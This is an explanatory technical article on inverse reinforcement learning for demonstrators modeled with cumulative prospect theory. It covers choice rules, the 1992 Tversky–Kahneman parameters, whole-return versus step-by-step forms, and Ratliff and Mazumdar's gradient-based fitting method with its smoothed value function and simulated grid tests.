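# Inverse reinforcement learning from experts modeled with prospect theory

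## What are inverse reinforcement learning and cumulative prospect theory?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An analyst records the behavior of a demonstrator, who may be a person or a simulated agent, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function is a set of numbers expressing how much the demonstrator values each outcome or step. Engineers use IRL when nobody can write those numbers by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the largest published application, in which the developers of Google Maps estimated a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

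In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which describes how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. It conflicts with IRL's usual assumption that people choose whatever brings the most reward on average. Some researchers have therefore adapted IRL to demonstrators who follow CPT. They must then estimate how the person perceives gains, losses and probabilities, as well as what the person wants.

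### Rewards, policies and noisy choices

IRL methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor d between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the next step's value relative to the present one.

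*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who finds a betting coupon. The safe bet pays 20 euros with probability 0.95. The risky bet costs 5 euros extra and, after that fee, brings 50 euros with probability 0.51, nothing with probability 0.05 and a loss of 5 euros with probability 0.44. Holding the coupon is a state, the two bets are actions, and the euros are rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The safe bet brings 19 euros on average and the risky bet 23.3, so the policy that maximizes expected reward is to always take the risky bet.

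Suppose now that the person will find a second coupon one step later, and that d is 0.9. The state value (V) is what someone in a given state can expect from that state onward. With the first coupon in hand it is 23.3 + 0.9 × 23.3, or about 44.3 euros, provided the person chooses well both times. The action value (Q) is the same quantity after a particular first move: 44.3 for the risky bet, and 19 + 0.9 × 23.3, or about 40.0, for the safe one. In general

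Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + d × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in s.

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, inferring the reward from behavior, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for demonstrators who behave optimally. But people don't always choose consistently. Someone who gets the same coupon ten times may well take the risky bet seven times and the safe one three times, and under strict optimality those three safe choices would rule out a reward function that is otherwise right.

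Most later methods allow for this with a noisy choice rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(s, a′)),

with the sum over all actions a′ available in s. The multiplier η is the choice precision. At η = 0 the person picks at random. At η = 0.1 per euro, the gap of 4.3 euros between the two bets gives the risky one a probability of 0.61, and at η = 1 it gets 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats this multiplier as an index of how consistent a person's decisions are. The number has no meaning apart from the unit of reward, however, because only the product of η and a difference in value enters the rule, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. An analyst who switches from euros to cents has to divide η by a hundred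 to predict the same behavior.

The exponential form is convenient, but there are also arguments for it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from two axioms. The first, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is roughly that removing an option should not change the odds between the remaining options. The second, monotonicity, is that a better action gets more probability. Economists derive the same formula without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. Suppose a person always picks the best option, but random shocks that the analyst cannot observe shift the person's tastes. Rawat and Rust show that if those shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the analyst will see choices that follow the noisy choice rule exactly. In that derivation, a smoothed maximum, (1/η) log Σ exp(η Q), replaces the plain maximum in the state value, so papers with the same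 choice rule can still assign slightly different values to the future.

Given a choice rule, IRL becomes maximum likelihood estimation. The probability of a recorded sequence of choices under a candidate reward function is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, as *Showing versus Doing* (2026) explains. The probabilities of moving between states do not depend on the reward, so they can be left out. The analyst guesses a reward function, solves the Markov decision process for its action values, computes the probability of every recorded action, and adjusts the guess to raise the product, repeating these steps until no adjustment helps. Often the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features such as travel time and distance, so the analyst only has to find the weights. Rawat and Rust note that, under the smoothed version of the rule, the search ends when the fitted policy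 accumulates the same discounted features, on average, as the demonstrator did. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used this principle to fit the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths they had held back. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best one.

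Choices reveal only the differences between action values. Infinitely many reward functions produce the same differences, so there is never a unique best-fitting reward function. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states this for both optimal and noisy demonstrators.

### Cumulative prospect theory

A person who maximizes expected reward values a gamble by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes people who instead consider gains and losses relative to a reference point, and multiply each by a decision weight that can differ from its probability.

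The reference point (x0) is the level that separates gains from losses. Tversky and Kahneman set it at zero, a neutral outcome, and remarked that no formal theory of how people frame their options was available; where x0 lies outside the laboratory is a question in its own right. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, write it explicitly. In that notation the value function (v) is

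v(x) = (x − x0)^α for gains, where x ≥ x0,

v(x) = −λ (x0 − x)^β for losses, where x < x0.

Exponents below one produce diminishing sensitivity, so the step from 100 to 110 dollars matters less than the step from 0 to 10. The loss aversion parameter λ multiplies losses relative to gains. If λ = 2 and the exponents for gains and losses are equal, losing 50 dollars hurts twice as much as winning 50 dollars pleases.

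Probability weighting (w) has one curve for gains and another for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

When γ and δ are 1, these functions return the probability unchanged. At the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the curves are steep near the ends and flatter in the middle. People weight a 5 percent chance of a gain at about 0.13 and a 95 percent chance at about 0.79, and they respond little to a change from 40 to 50 percent.

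The theory is called "cumulative" because it applies w to cumulative probabilities. The decision weight of a gain is w⁺ of the probability of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the probability of doing strictly better. The decision weight of a loss is w⁻ of the probability of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the probability of doing strictly worse. The CPT value of the gamble is the sum of v(x) times the decision weight of x over all outcomes x.

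Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll. The player wins the number rolled in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The weight is w⁺(1/6) for winning 6, w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6) for winning 4, and w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3) for winning 2. With their estimate of γ, these weights are about 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, so the largest win gets more than half of the total weight on gains, although all three wins are equally likely.

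The subtraction corrects a flaw in Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 theory, which transformed each probability separately and could therefore rank a gamble below another that is never better and sometimes worse. For example, if each outcome of an even chance of 99 or 100 dollars gets its own weight of 0.42, the weights add up to only 0.84, and the theory values the gamble the same as a sure 82 dollars, though it cannot pay less than 99. Cumulative weights for pure gains always add up to 1, which prevents this error. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites CPT but fits its parameters to language models with a formula that weights each probability separately. For a gamble with a single gain, a single loss or one of each, the two methods give the same result.

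Even in cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the weights for a gamble that mixes gains and losses need not add up to 1, because gains and losses have separate weighting curves. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a study of robots that work alongside people, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) rescale the weights to add up to 1. Rescaling keeps the sign of the gamble's CPT value but changes its size, which affects the predicted choice between a mixed gamble and another option. Parameters from models with and without rescaling are therefore not quite interchangeable.

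The usual parameter values come from an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom came for three one-hour sessions and received a flat 25 dollars. A computer displayed a gamble together with seven sure sums, and the student chose between the gamble and each sum. A second, finer set of seven then narrowed down the sum that was worth as much as the gamble. The students did this for 56 gambles with only gains or only losses, which makes 784 judgments a head, and solved eight further problems, most of them with a possible loss. Fitting each student separately, Tversky and Kahneman found these medians:

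| Parameter | 1992 median |
|---|---|
| α, exponent for gains | 0.88 |
| β, exponent for losses | 0.88 |
| λ, loss aversion | 2.25 |
| γ, probability weighting for gains | 0.61 |
| δ, probability weighting for losses | 0.69 |

Individual answers were noisy. The correlation between the students' valuations of the same gamble in different sessions averaged only 0.55. But 22 of the 25 students showed the same qualitative pattern, avoiding risk with likely gains and unlikely losses and seeking it with unlikely gains and likely losses.

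Authors in this field reuse the same few Greek letters for different things, sometimes within one paper. The symbols below keep one meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning | Conflicting usage |
|---|---|---|
| β | exponent for losses | discount factor in Rawat and Rust; both loss exponent and choice precision in Tian and colleagues |
| λ | loss aversion | noise temperature, equal to 1/η, in *Showing versus Doing* |
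| γ | probability weighting for gains | also the discount factor in Kwon and colleagues |
| η | choice precision | θ in Kwon and colleagues; 1/σ in Rawat and Rust |
| d | discount factor | γ with a tilde in Tian and colleagues |
| V | state value | CPT value of a whole gamble in Tversky and Kahneman |

### A sure 100 dollars or a gamble for 130

Kwon and colleagues motivate their work with a choice between 100 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 130 dollars with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays 104 dollars on average, yet people tend to take the certain 100.

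With the reference point at zero and the 1992 median parameters, the sure sum has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. For the gamble, v(130) is about 72.5 and w⁺(0.8) is about 0.607, which gives a value of about 44.0. This person therefore clearly prefers the sure sum, and the gamble is worth no more to them than a certain 74 dollars. Nearly all of this comes from the probability weighting. With the curved value function and an undistorted probability of 0.8, the gamble would have a value of 58.0, slightly more than the sure sum.

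The coupon bet turns around too. With what they call standard choices for the functions, Brihaye and colleagues compute a CPT value of 11.07 for the safe bet and 10.19 for the risky one. (The 1992 medians put the risky bet nearer 9.5, which leaves the order as it was.)

Loss aversion affects gambles in which the person can lose, such as an even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100, which brings 25 dollars on average. The gain contributes 0.421 × 82.2, or 34.6, and the loss contributes −2.25 × 0.454 × 57.5, or about −58.8. The total is −24.2, so the person declines, because declining is worth zero. With λ at 1, the total would be +8.5 and the person would accept. With λ at 2.25, the prize would have to reach about 274 dollars before the bet became acceptable. Tversky and Kahneman's students required a median of only 202 dollars for the same possible loss. The median parameters are therefore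 a fair starting point, but they overstate the reluctance of the students from whom they were estimated.

An IRL method that assumes expected reward can conclude that someone who consistently takes the sure 100 is choosing at random. Suppose the demonstrator faces the same choice ten times and takes the sure sum nine times. If the analyst equates reward with dollars, only η is left to fit. The gamble is worth four dollars more on average, so at any positive η the noisy choice rule gives the sure sum a probability below one half. The best fit is therefore η = 0, which makes both options equally likely. Kwon and colleagues also object that, under this rule, a uniform guess is the closest one can get to someone who prefers the option with the lower expected reward. With CPT at the 1992 medians and η at about 0.16, the predicted probability of taking the sure sum is 0.9, as observed.

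The objection is less decisive against IRL proper, where the reward is unknown and the analyst can adjust it until it fits the choices. But the inferred reward is then wrong. If 100 dollars has a reward of 57.5, receiving nothing has a reward of 0, and η is unchanged, the analyst has to give 130 dollars a reward of 55.0 to reproduce the nine choices in ten, since 0.8 × 55.0 is 44.0. The fit is perfect, but it implies that the demonstrator would rather have 100 dollars than 130 when both are certain. A higher η would permit a more plausible reward, but 130 dollars would still have to be worth less than 1.25 times as much as 100, which understates how much this person cares about the extra money. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the general point that identifying the reward correctly depends on modeling the human correctly.

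With more data of the right kind, the analyst could detect the mistake but still not know how to correct it. If both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between 100 dollars with probability 0.25 and 130 dollars with probability 0.2. Under the 1992 median parameters, the person now chooses the 130 dollars, which has a prospect-theory value of 18.9 compared with 16.7 for the 100 dollars. No reward function can explain both this choice and the first one if the person maximizes expected reward, because dividing both probabilities by four shrinks the difference in expected reward between the options but doesn't change its sign. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect, and Tversky and Kahneman list it among the violations of expected utility that experimenters have found both with and without real money at stake. An analyst who observes both choices and still assumes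 that the person maximizes expected reward must treat one of them as noise.

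## How does prospect theory apply to decisions made over many steps?

CPT assigns a value to a single gamble, but a demonstrator in a Markov decision process makes a series of choices. To apply CPT there, an analyst has to decide what the demonstrator treats as a gain or a loss. It could be the total at the end, the outlook at each step or, for someone still learning, the surprise at each step. Researchers have built models on all three. These models predict different behavior for the same person, so what an analyst infers from a person's behavior depends on the model.

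### Three places for the theory

Let CPT(X) stand for the CPT value of an uncertain amount X. In the whole-return form, the person adds up the discounted rewards of an entire trajectory and evaluates the total as one large gamble. A policy is then worth

CPT(r₀ + d r₁ + d² r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. CPT entered reinforcement learning in this form with Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2016. Their application was traffic lights. The reference point for each route was the delay under lights with fixed timing, so a shorter delay counted as a gain. In simulation, the lights they tuned for CPT value scored higher on CPT value than lights tuned for average delay. That confirms that the optimization works, but it doesn't tell us whether drivers would like the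 result.

The step-by-step form applies CPT afresh at every step, to the reward plus the discounted state value of wherever the step leads:

Q(s, a) = CPT(r(s, a) + d V(s′)).

The next state s′ is uncertain, so the amount in brackets is a gamble. The formula is the ordinary equation for the action value with CPT in place of the average. Lin used this approach in a 2013 dissertation, *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, and Tian and colleagues use it for two-player games. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) used it to develop learning algorithms for agents that don't know the transition probabilities. Their written definition averages over the next states before applying CPT, so probability weighting would have no effect when the reward is fixed, but their algorithm samples next states and applies CPT to the samples, as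 in the formula above.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested their cumulative prospect theory (CPT) algorithms on simulated grids with obstacles. On the larger grid, an agent trained with one of these algorithms hit the obstacle with the smallest penalty 0.01 times per trip on average, compared with 29.82 times for an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning. They interpret the avoidance as humanlike, but no people took part, and their value function has no loss aversion (λ is 1). The comparison is also doubtful, because an agent that hits an obstacle about thirty times per trip, at ten times the penalty for an ordinary step, has probably not learned to minimize its expected total penalty.

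In the step-by-step form, the output of the value function at one step becomes part of its input at the step before. With the 1992 median parameters and no discounting (d = 1), a certain gain of 100 dollars is worth 57.5 at the step where it arrives and 35.4 one step earlier. A certain loss of 100 dollars is worth −129.5 and then −162.5. Losses therefore grow with distance and gains shrink, which an analyst could easily mistake for impatience in the case of gains.

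The third form concerns people who learn from experience. Such a person has an estimate V(s) of the state value, takes a step, receives a reward r and arrives in s′. The temporal-difference error is

r + d V(s′) − V(s),

the amount by which the step turned out better than expected. Ordinary learning adds a small fraction k of this error to V(s). Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, first pass the error through a function shaped like the value function of prospect theory:

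V(s) ← V(s) + k × v(r + d V(s′) − V(s)).

The person's own expectation therefore serves as the reference point. This produces an effect similar to probability weighting without including it explicitly. Suppose a person repeatedly plays an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, with λ at 2.25 and both exponents at 1. The person's estimate of the gamble's value settles at −7.7 dollars, where the effects of good and bad surprises balance. Averaging the two outcomes with probabilities of 0.31 for the win and 0.69 for the loss, instead of one half each, gives the same number. Shen and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning converges, and Ratliff and Mazumdar later based an inverse method on this kind of learning rule.

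### One bet, offered twice

The same bet shows how much the whole-return and step-by-step forms can differ when a person may play it up to twice. This example uses the 1992 median parameters and no discounting. The whole-return form keeps the reference point at the person's wealth before the first bet, while the step-by-step form measures the gain or loss at each step afresh from zero.

A single bet is worth 0.421 × 105.9 − 2.25 × 0.454 × 57.5, or −14.2, so both forms reject it. Two bets together produce a gain of 400 dollars with probability 1/4, a gain of 100 with probability 1/2 and a loss of 200 with probability 1/4. In the whole-return form that is worth

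0.291 × 194.9 + 0.278 × 57.5 − 2.25 × 0.294 × 105.9 = 2.7,

and the person prefers playing twice to not playing. In the step-by-step form, the second bet is worth −14.2 when the person gets to it. This turns the outcomes of the first bet into 185.8 and −114.2, and the plan as a whole is worth −24.3.

| Plan | Whole-return value | Step-by-step value |
|---|---|---|
| Play neither bet | 0 | 0 |
| Play the first bet only | −14.2 | −14.2 |
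| Play both bets | 2.7 | −24.3 |
| Play the second bet only after a win | 5.4 | −17.0 |
| Play the second bet only after a loss | −16.9 | −21.5 |

Suppose an analyst watches someone who must commit to both bets or neither, and the person takes both. If the analyst keeps the other parameters at their medians and ignores choice noise, the whole-return form implies that λ is below 2.34, while the step-by-step form implies that it is below 1.71. The typical student of 1992, with a λ of 2.25, could therefore be the demonstrator only under the whole-return form. A λ fitted to a task with several steps is hard to interpret unless the analyst states which form they used.

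### Why planning backward fails

Ordinary planning works backward. The planner finds the best action at the last step, uses its value to find the best action at the step before, and so on. This method, the Bellman recursion, relies on the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal once the planner reaches it. The whole-return form violates that principle, as the two bets show.

The best plan in the table is to play once and continue only after a win. But someone who has just lost the first bet no longer wants to stop. Stopping means a certain loss of 100 dollars, with a value of −129.5, while playing again means an even chance of ending 100 ahead or 200 behind, with a value of −84.0. After a win, the person also prefers to continue, by 115.3 to 105.9. A planner who works backward will therefore choose to play both bets, with a value of 2.7, instead of the best plan, with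 a value of 5.4.

Both parts of CPT contribute to the failure. Because the value function is curved, the appeal of another 200 dollars depends on how much the person has already won or lost. Decision weights also do not multiply as probabilities do. The probability of winning twice is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which gets a weight of 0.291 if the person evaluates the whole plan at once, but 0.421 × 0.421 = 0.177 if they weight each step separately. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) adds that the weights depend on how the possible totals rank, so a small change of policy in one branch can alter the ranking for all the others.

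Economists call the change of mind after a loss time inconsistency. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) distinguishes naive gamblers, who make a new plan at every moment without foreseeing that they will abandon it, from sophisticated gamblers, who anticipate what their later selves will do and plan around it. A sophisticated gambler never stops later than a naive one. In this example the two behave identically. The naive gambler enters intending to quit after a loss and then doesn't, while the sophisticated gambler knows in advance that he won't quit but enters anyway, because playing both bets still beats playing neither. Only someone who can make a binding commitment follows the plan worth 5.4. The analyst must therefore also make an assumption about foresight and commitment, and cannot tell the naive gambler from the sophisticated one by these choices alone.

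### Memory and deliberate randomness

Ordinary Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time and does not randomize. Under the whole-return form, the best policy may not be this simple. For example, the best plan for the two bets depends on past reward, since it continues after a win and stops after a loss.

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, examine when a person's best choice depends on past reward. Without probability weighting, the person can ignore past reward if the value function is a straight line or an exponential. With weighting, past reward can matter even if the value function is exponential. In their counterexample, the person first receives 1 or 0 with equal probability and then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance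 of 2 or 0. The best policy that ignores the first reward has a CPT value of 0.616, while a policy that gambles with probability 0.4 after a first reward of 1, and never after a 0, achieves 0.625. They also prove that when rewards are a fixed function of state and action, the person can choose optimally using only the current state, the time and the reward accumulated so far.

Randomizing can raise the CPT value because it creates small probabilities of good outcomes, which CPT overweights. Lepel and Barakat illustrate this with an action that pays 1 for certain and another that pays 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. They use an extreme weighting function that gives a 10 percent chance a weight of 0.5. The certain action is then worth 1 and the risky one 1.08, but choosing the risky one with probability 0.2 and the certain one otherwise is worth 1.19. Randomizing can also help under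 the 1992 median parameters. If the person with the two bets tosses a coin to decide whether to play, and then continues only after a win, the value rises from 5.4 to 7.3.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the noisy choice rule attributes variation in a person's choices to limited choice precision (η). A demonstrator who follows the whole-return form may vary their choices on purpose, and the analyst would then underestimate how precisely the person chooses.

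### Computing the best policy

Prashanth and colleagues had no Bellman recursion to use, so they searched directly among policies. Their method makes two versions of a policy by shifting all its parameters at once, slightly in a random direction for one and in the opposite direction for the other. It then simulates both and moves the policy toward the one with the higher estimated CPT value. The method needs only these estimates, but the number of simulations grows with the number of policy parameters.

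Lepel and Barakat replace the random nudges with a formula for the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. An ordinary policy-gradient method simulates trajectories and makes the actions in them more likely in proportion to the total reward R. For CPT, they prove, a different score has to take the place of R. For a trajectory that ends in a gain, it is

φ(R) = ∫ w⁺′(P(v(R′) > z)) dz, with z running from 0 to v(R),

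where w⁺′ is the slope of the weighting function and R′ is the total from another trajectory under the same policy. Losses have a matching term with a minus sign. The weighting curve is steep near zero, so unusually high totals earn extra credit. The algorithm estimates the score by simulating a batch of trajectories and sorting their totals, and the number it needs depends only logarithmically on the number of policy parameters.

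However, the method is only guaranteed to converge to policies that no small adjustment improves, which may not be the best ones. The number of trajectories needed to get within ε of such a policy grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. The proof requires a weighting function whose slope changes smoothly. The 1992 function becomes infinitely steep near zero, so Lepel and Barakat suggest a version with modified ends. They assume v and w are known and leave inferring people's preferences to future work.

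Brihaye and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees for a narrower class of problems, in which the person receives a single reward on reaching one of several target states. In that setting, CPT value depends only on the probability of ending in each target. Their algorithm describes every combination of probabilities that some policy can achieve, then searches these combinations for the highest CPT value. The best policy may have to randomize, but it doesn't need memory, because no reward accumulates along the way. The algorithm terminates with an answer as precise as the user requests, though its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Computing the CPT value of a fixed policy takes only polynomial time.

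An IRL method that solves the decision problem again for every candidate set of parameters multiplies the computation required. The step-by-step form needs less computation than the whole-return form because it keeps a recursion, but the convergence proof of Ramasubramanian and colleagues assumes a weighting function of limited steepness, which again excludes the 1992 curve. Mirzanejad and colleagues offer a compromise for the whole-return form, in which they summarize the distribution of totals with a limited number of slices, plan backward with these summaries, and evaluate each resulting policy on its full distribution, up to rounding. Their method bounds how far the policy could be from the best one, but it covers only probability weighting, not the prospect-theory value function.

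### Which form do people follow?

The evidence is limited, and the most direct human data come from Shen and colleagues. Their risk-sensitive learning rule fitted people's choices significantly better than the ordinary rule, and its transformed error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in processing reward. These results support applying a value function to surprises during learning, but they provide little evidence about how people plan ahead when they know the probabilities.

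The studies of the other two forms by Prashanth, Ramasubramanian, Lepel and their coauthors contain simulations and proofs, but no data on human choices with which to compare the forms. In slides on the 2016 paper, Prashanth and colleagues listed a crowdsourced experiment to validate CPT as future work. A useful experiment could offer people the two bets. Turning down the single bet but committing to play it twice would contradict the step-by-step form, at least if choice noise is low.

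Such an experiment would also need to control what happens after the last recorded step. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that maximizes expected reward but can go bankrupt. It chooses between a certain gain of 1 and a bet that wins 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The bet gains 5.1 on average, yet the agent takes the certain 1 whenever a loss could bankrupt it. Even far from bankruptcy, losing the bet lowers the agent's state value 2.23 times as much as winning raises it, although the loss is only 1.25 times as large as the gain. An analyst can explain this caution without prospect theory by including bankruptcy in the Markov decision process, but will wrongly infer loss aversion if it is left out.

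## How are the parameters fitted when the reward is known?

When the analyst already knows the demonstrator's reward at each step, in dollars or points, the problem is smaller than in most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because only the value function (v) is missing. *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, December 2017) presented a method for finding it. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) added proofs and further tests, and a shorter journal version followed in 2020. Their demonstrator learns from surprises, as in the model of Shen and colleagues, but has finished learning before the analyst starts recording.

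### From choices back to loss aversion

The demonstrator uses the learning rule of Shen and colleagues to update action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + k × v(r + d max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Here k is the step size, y is the surprise (the term in brackets), and the maximum is taken over the actions available in the next state. Learning settles when v(y) averages zero over the possible next states.

Ratliff and Mazumdar fit four parameters: a multiplier for gains, a multiplier for losses, and the exponents α and β. Doubling both multipliers doubles v everywhere without changing the relative weight of gains and losses, so only their ratio, the loss aversion λ, can affect choices. At most three of the four parameters can therefore be inferred from behavior.

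The even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100 is simple enough to solve by hand. With both exponents at 1, the good and bad surprises balance when 200 − Q = λ(100 + Q), so

Q = (200 − 100λ) / (1 + λ).

Suppose a person accepts this bet in 20 of 100 offers, declining is worth zero, and the analyst assumes a choice precision (η) of 0.1 per dollar. With a first guess of λ = 2.25, the bet's value Q is −7.7 dollars and the predicted probability of acceptance is 0.32, which is too high. The derivative of Q with respect to λ is −28.4 there, so raising λ by 0.1 lowers Q by about 2.8 dollars. The analyst therefore raises λ, and the fit is best at 2.48, where Q is −13.9 dollars and the predicted probability is 0.20.

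With many states there is no such formula for Q. A parameter changes the value of an action directly, but also through the values of later states and through which action is best there. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out the same double dependence for the parameters of a reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) had a way around it, which is to treat the derivative itself as the solution of an equation much like Bellman's. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove a corresponding result for the parameters of v. If θ is one of those parameters and g(s, a) is the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to it, then

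average of [∂v/∂θ + v′(y) × (d g(s′, a*) − g(s, a))] = 0,

where v′ is the slope of the value function and a* is the best action in s′. The first term is the direct effect of θ on how a surprise feels. The second is the effect of changed expectations. For the bet, the direct effect of λ averages −46.2 and the slope averages 1.625, and dividing one by the other gives −28.4 again. The equation can fail at parameter values where two actions tie for best, but such values have measure zero.

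For each guess of the parameters, the analyst repeats the transformed update until Q settles, and then a similar update until g settles. Each recorded choice of a in s then contributes

η × [g(s, a) − Σ P(a′ | s) g(s, a′)]

to the gradient of the log-likelihood. A line search decides how far to move along that gradient before the next round. The likelihood can have several peaks, so the result may depend on the first guess.

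### The kink at the reference point

The ordinary prospect-theory value function causes trouble in this procedure because, when α is below 1, its slope for gains, α y^(α − 1), grows without limit as the surprise y approaches zero. At α = 0.5, the slope is 5 for a surprise of 0.01 and 50 for a surprise of 0.0001.

Small surprises are normal here, because a step with a guaranteed outcome produces no surprise once expectations have settled. The computation therefore approaches the point where the slope is infinite. Suppose a payment of 1 is guaranteed, both exponents are 0.5, there is no loss aversion and the step size is 0.1. The estimate approaches 1, overshoots, and then keeps jumping between 0.0025 too high and 0.0025 too low. A smaller step size makes the jumps smaller but slows the computation everywhere else. The convergence proof requires a step size no larger than one divided by the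 steepest slope, and no positive step size meets that condition when the slope is infinite. The slope also appears in the equation for g, so the gradient is affected too.

Ratliff and Mazumdar's remedy is a smoothed version, which they call the ℓ-prospect function:

v(y) = (y + ε)^α − ε^α for gains,

v(y) = −λ [(−y + ε)^β − ε^β] for losses,

with a small positive ε. Each branch now starts a distance ε along the old curve, past the infinitely steep part, and the subtraction brings it back to zero at the reference point. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the slope there is 5. In the example with the sure payment, each update now roughly halves a small error instead of overshooting. The price is some distortion: a gain of 1 has a value of 0.905 instead of 1. At α = 0.88 it would be 0.991, so for the curvature that Tversky and Kahneman found the change hardly matters. Mazumdar and colleagues had earlier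 used a logarithm for the same purpose, but their logarithmic curve can only imitate exponents below 1.

The smoothing doesn't fully remove the kink. If α and β are equal, loss aversion still makes the slope jump by a factor of λ at the reference point, so the smoothed function doesn't quite meet the conditions of the theorem about the gradient, which assumes that the slope changes continuously. In practice, the step size caused more trouble, since small values made the computation too slow to be useful and large ones made it diverge. Ratliff and Mazumdar's program cut the step size whenever successive estimates moved apart and raised it again from time to time.

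### Simulated agents on a grid

The main tests used a small grid on which an agent could move in eight directions. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. Green squares gave a reward of 1 and black squares −1, and an agent that entered either stayed there. Dark gray squares gave −0.1 and all others 0.1. The analyst knew the discount factor, 0.95, and the choice precision, 4.

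Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated 1,000 trajectories from each of five agents, fitted the parameters from five random starting points, and kept the fit with the highest likelihood. They then measured the distance between the true and fitted policies in each state as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. A distance of 0.02 means that shifting 2 percent of the probability between actions would make the policies identical in that state. The mean distances over all states were as follows.

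| Agent | λ | α | β | Ordinary function | Smoothed function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

Every fitted policy had the same most likely path as the true one. The smoothed function did better for every agent, but small gaps mean little. Agent 2's exponents are both 1, which makes the two functions the same straight line, so its gap of 0.005 must come from the sampling or the search. Only agent 5 has a gap much larger than that.

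None of the five agents resembles the typical student in the 1992 study, whose exponents were both 0.88. Agents 3 to 5 have β above 1, so they avoid risk when choosing between losses, whereas prospect theory predicts that people seek it.

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested what happens when the analyst picks the wrong model. They drew 10,000 trajectories from a more humanlike agent, with λ at 2, α at 0.7 and β at 0.9, and fitted three functions. The ordinary and smoothed prospect functions both reached a mean distance of 0.015, while the entropic model, an exponential curve with a single parameter, reached 0.054. An exponential bends the same way everywhere, so it can't be concave for gains and convex for losses. The entropic fit still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so an analyst who checked only the path would not have noticed that the model was wrong.

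### How much data did the fits need?

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested how the error depends on the amount of data by varying the number of trajectories, n, up to 10,000. The mean distance was roughly 0.04 × n^(−0.54), so it shrank at close to the n^(−1/2) rate at which observed frequencies approach true probabilities. They concluded that the data, rather than the search for the best parameters, limited the accuracy.

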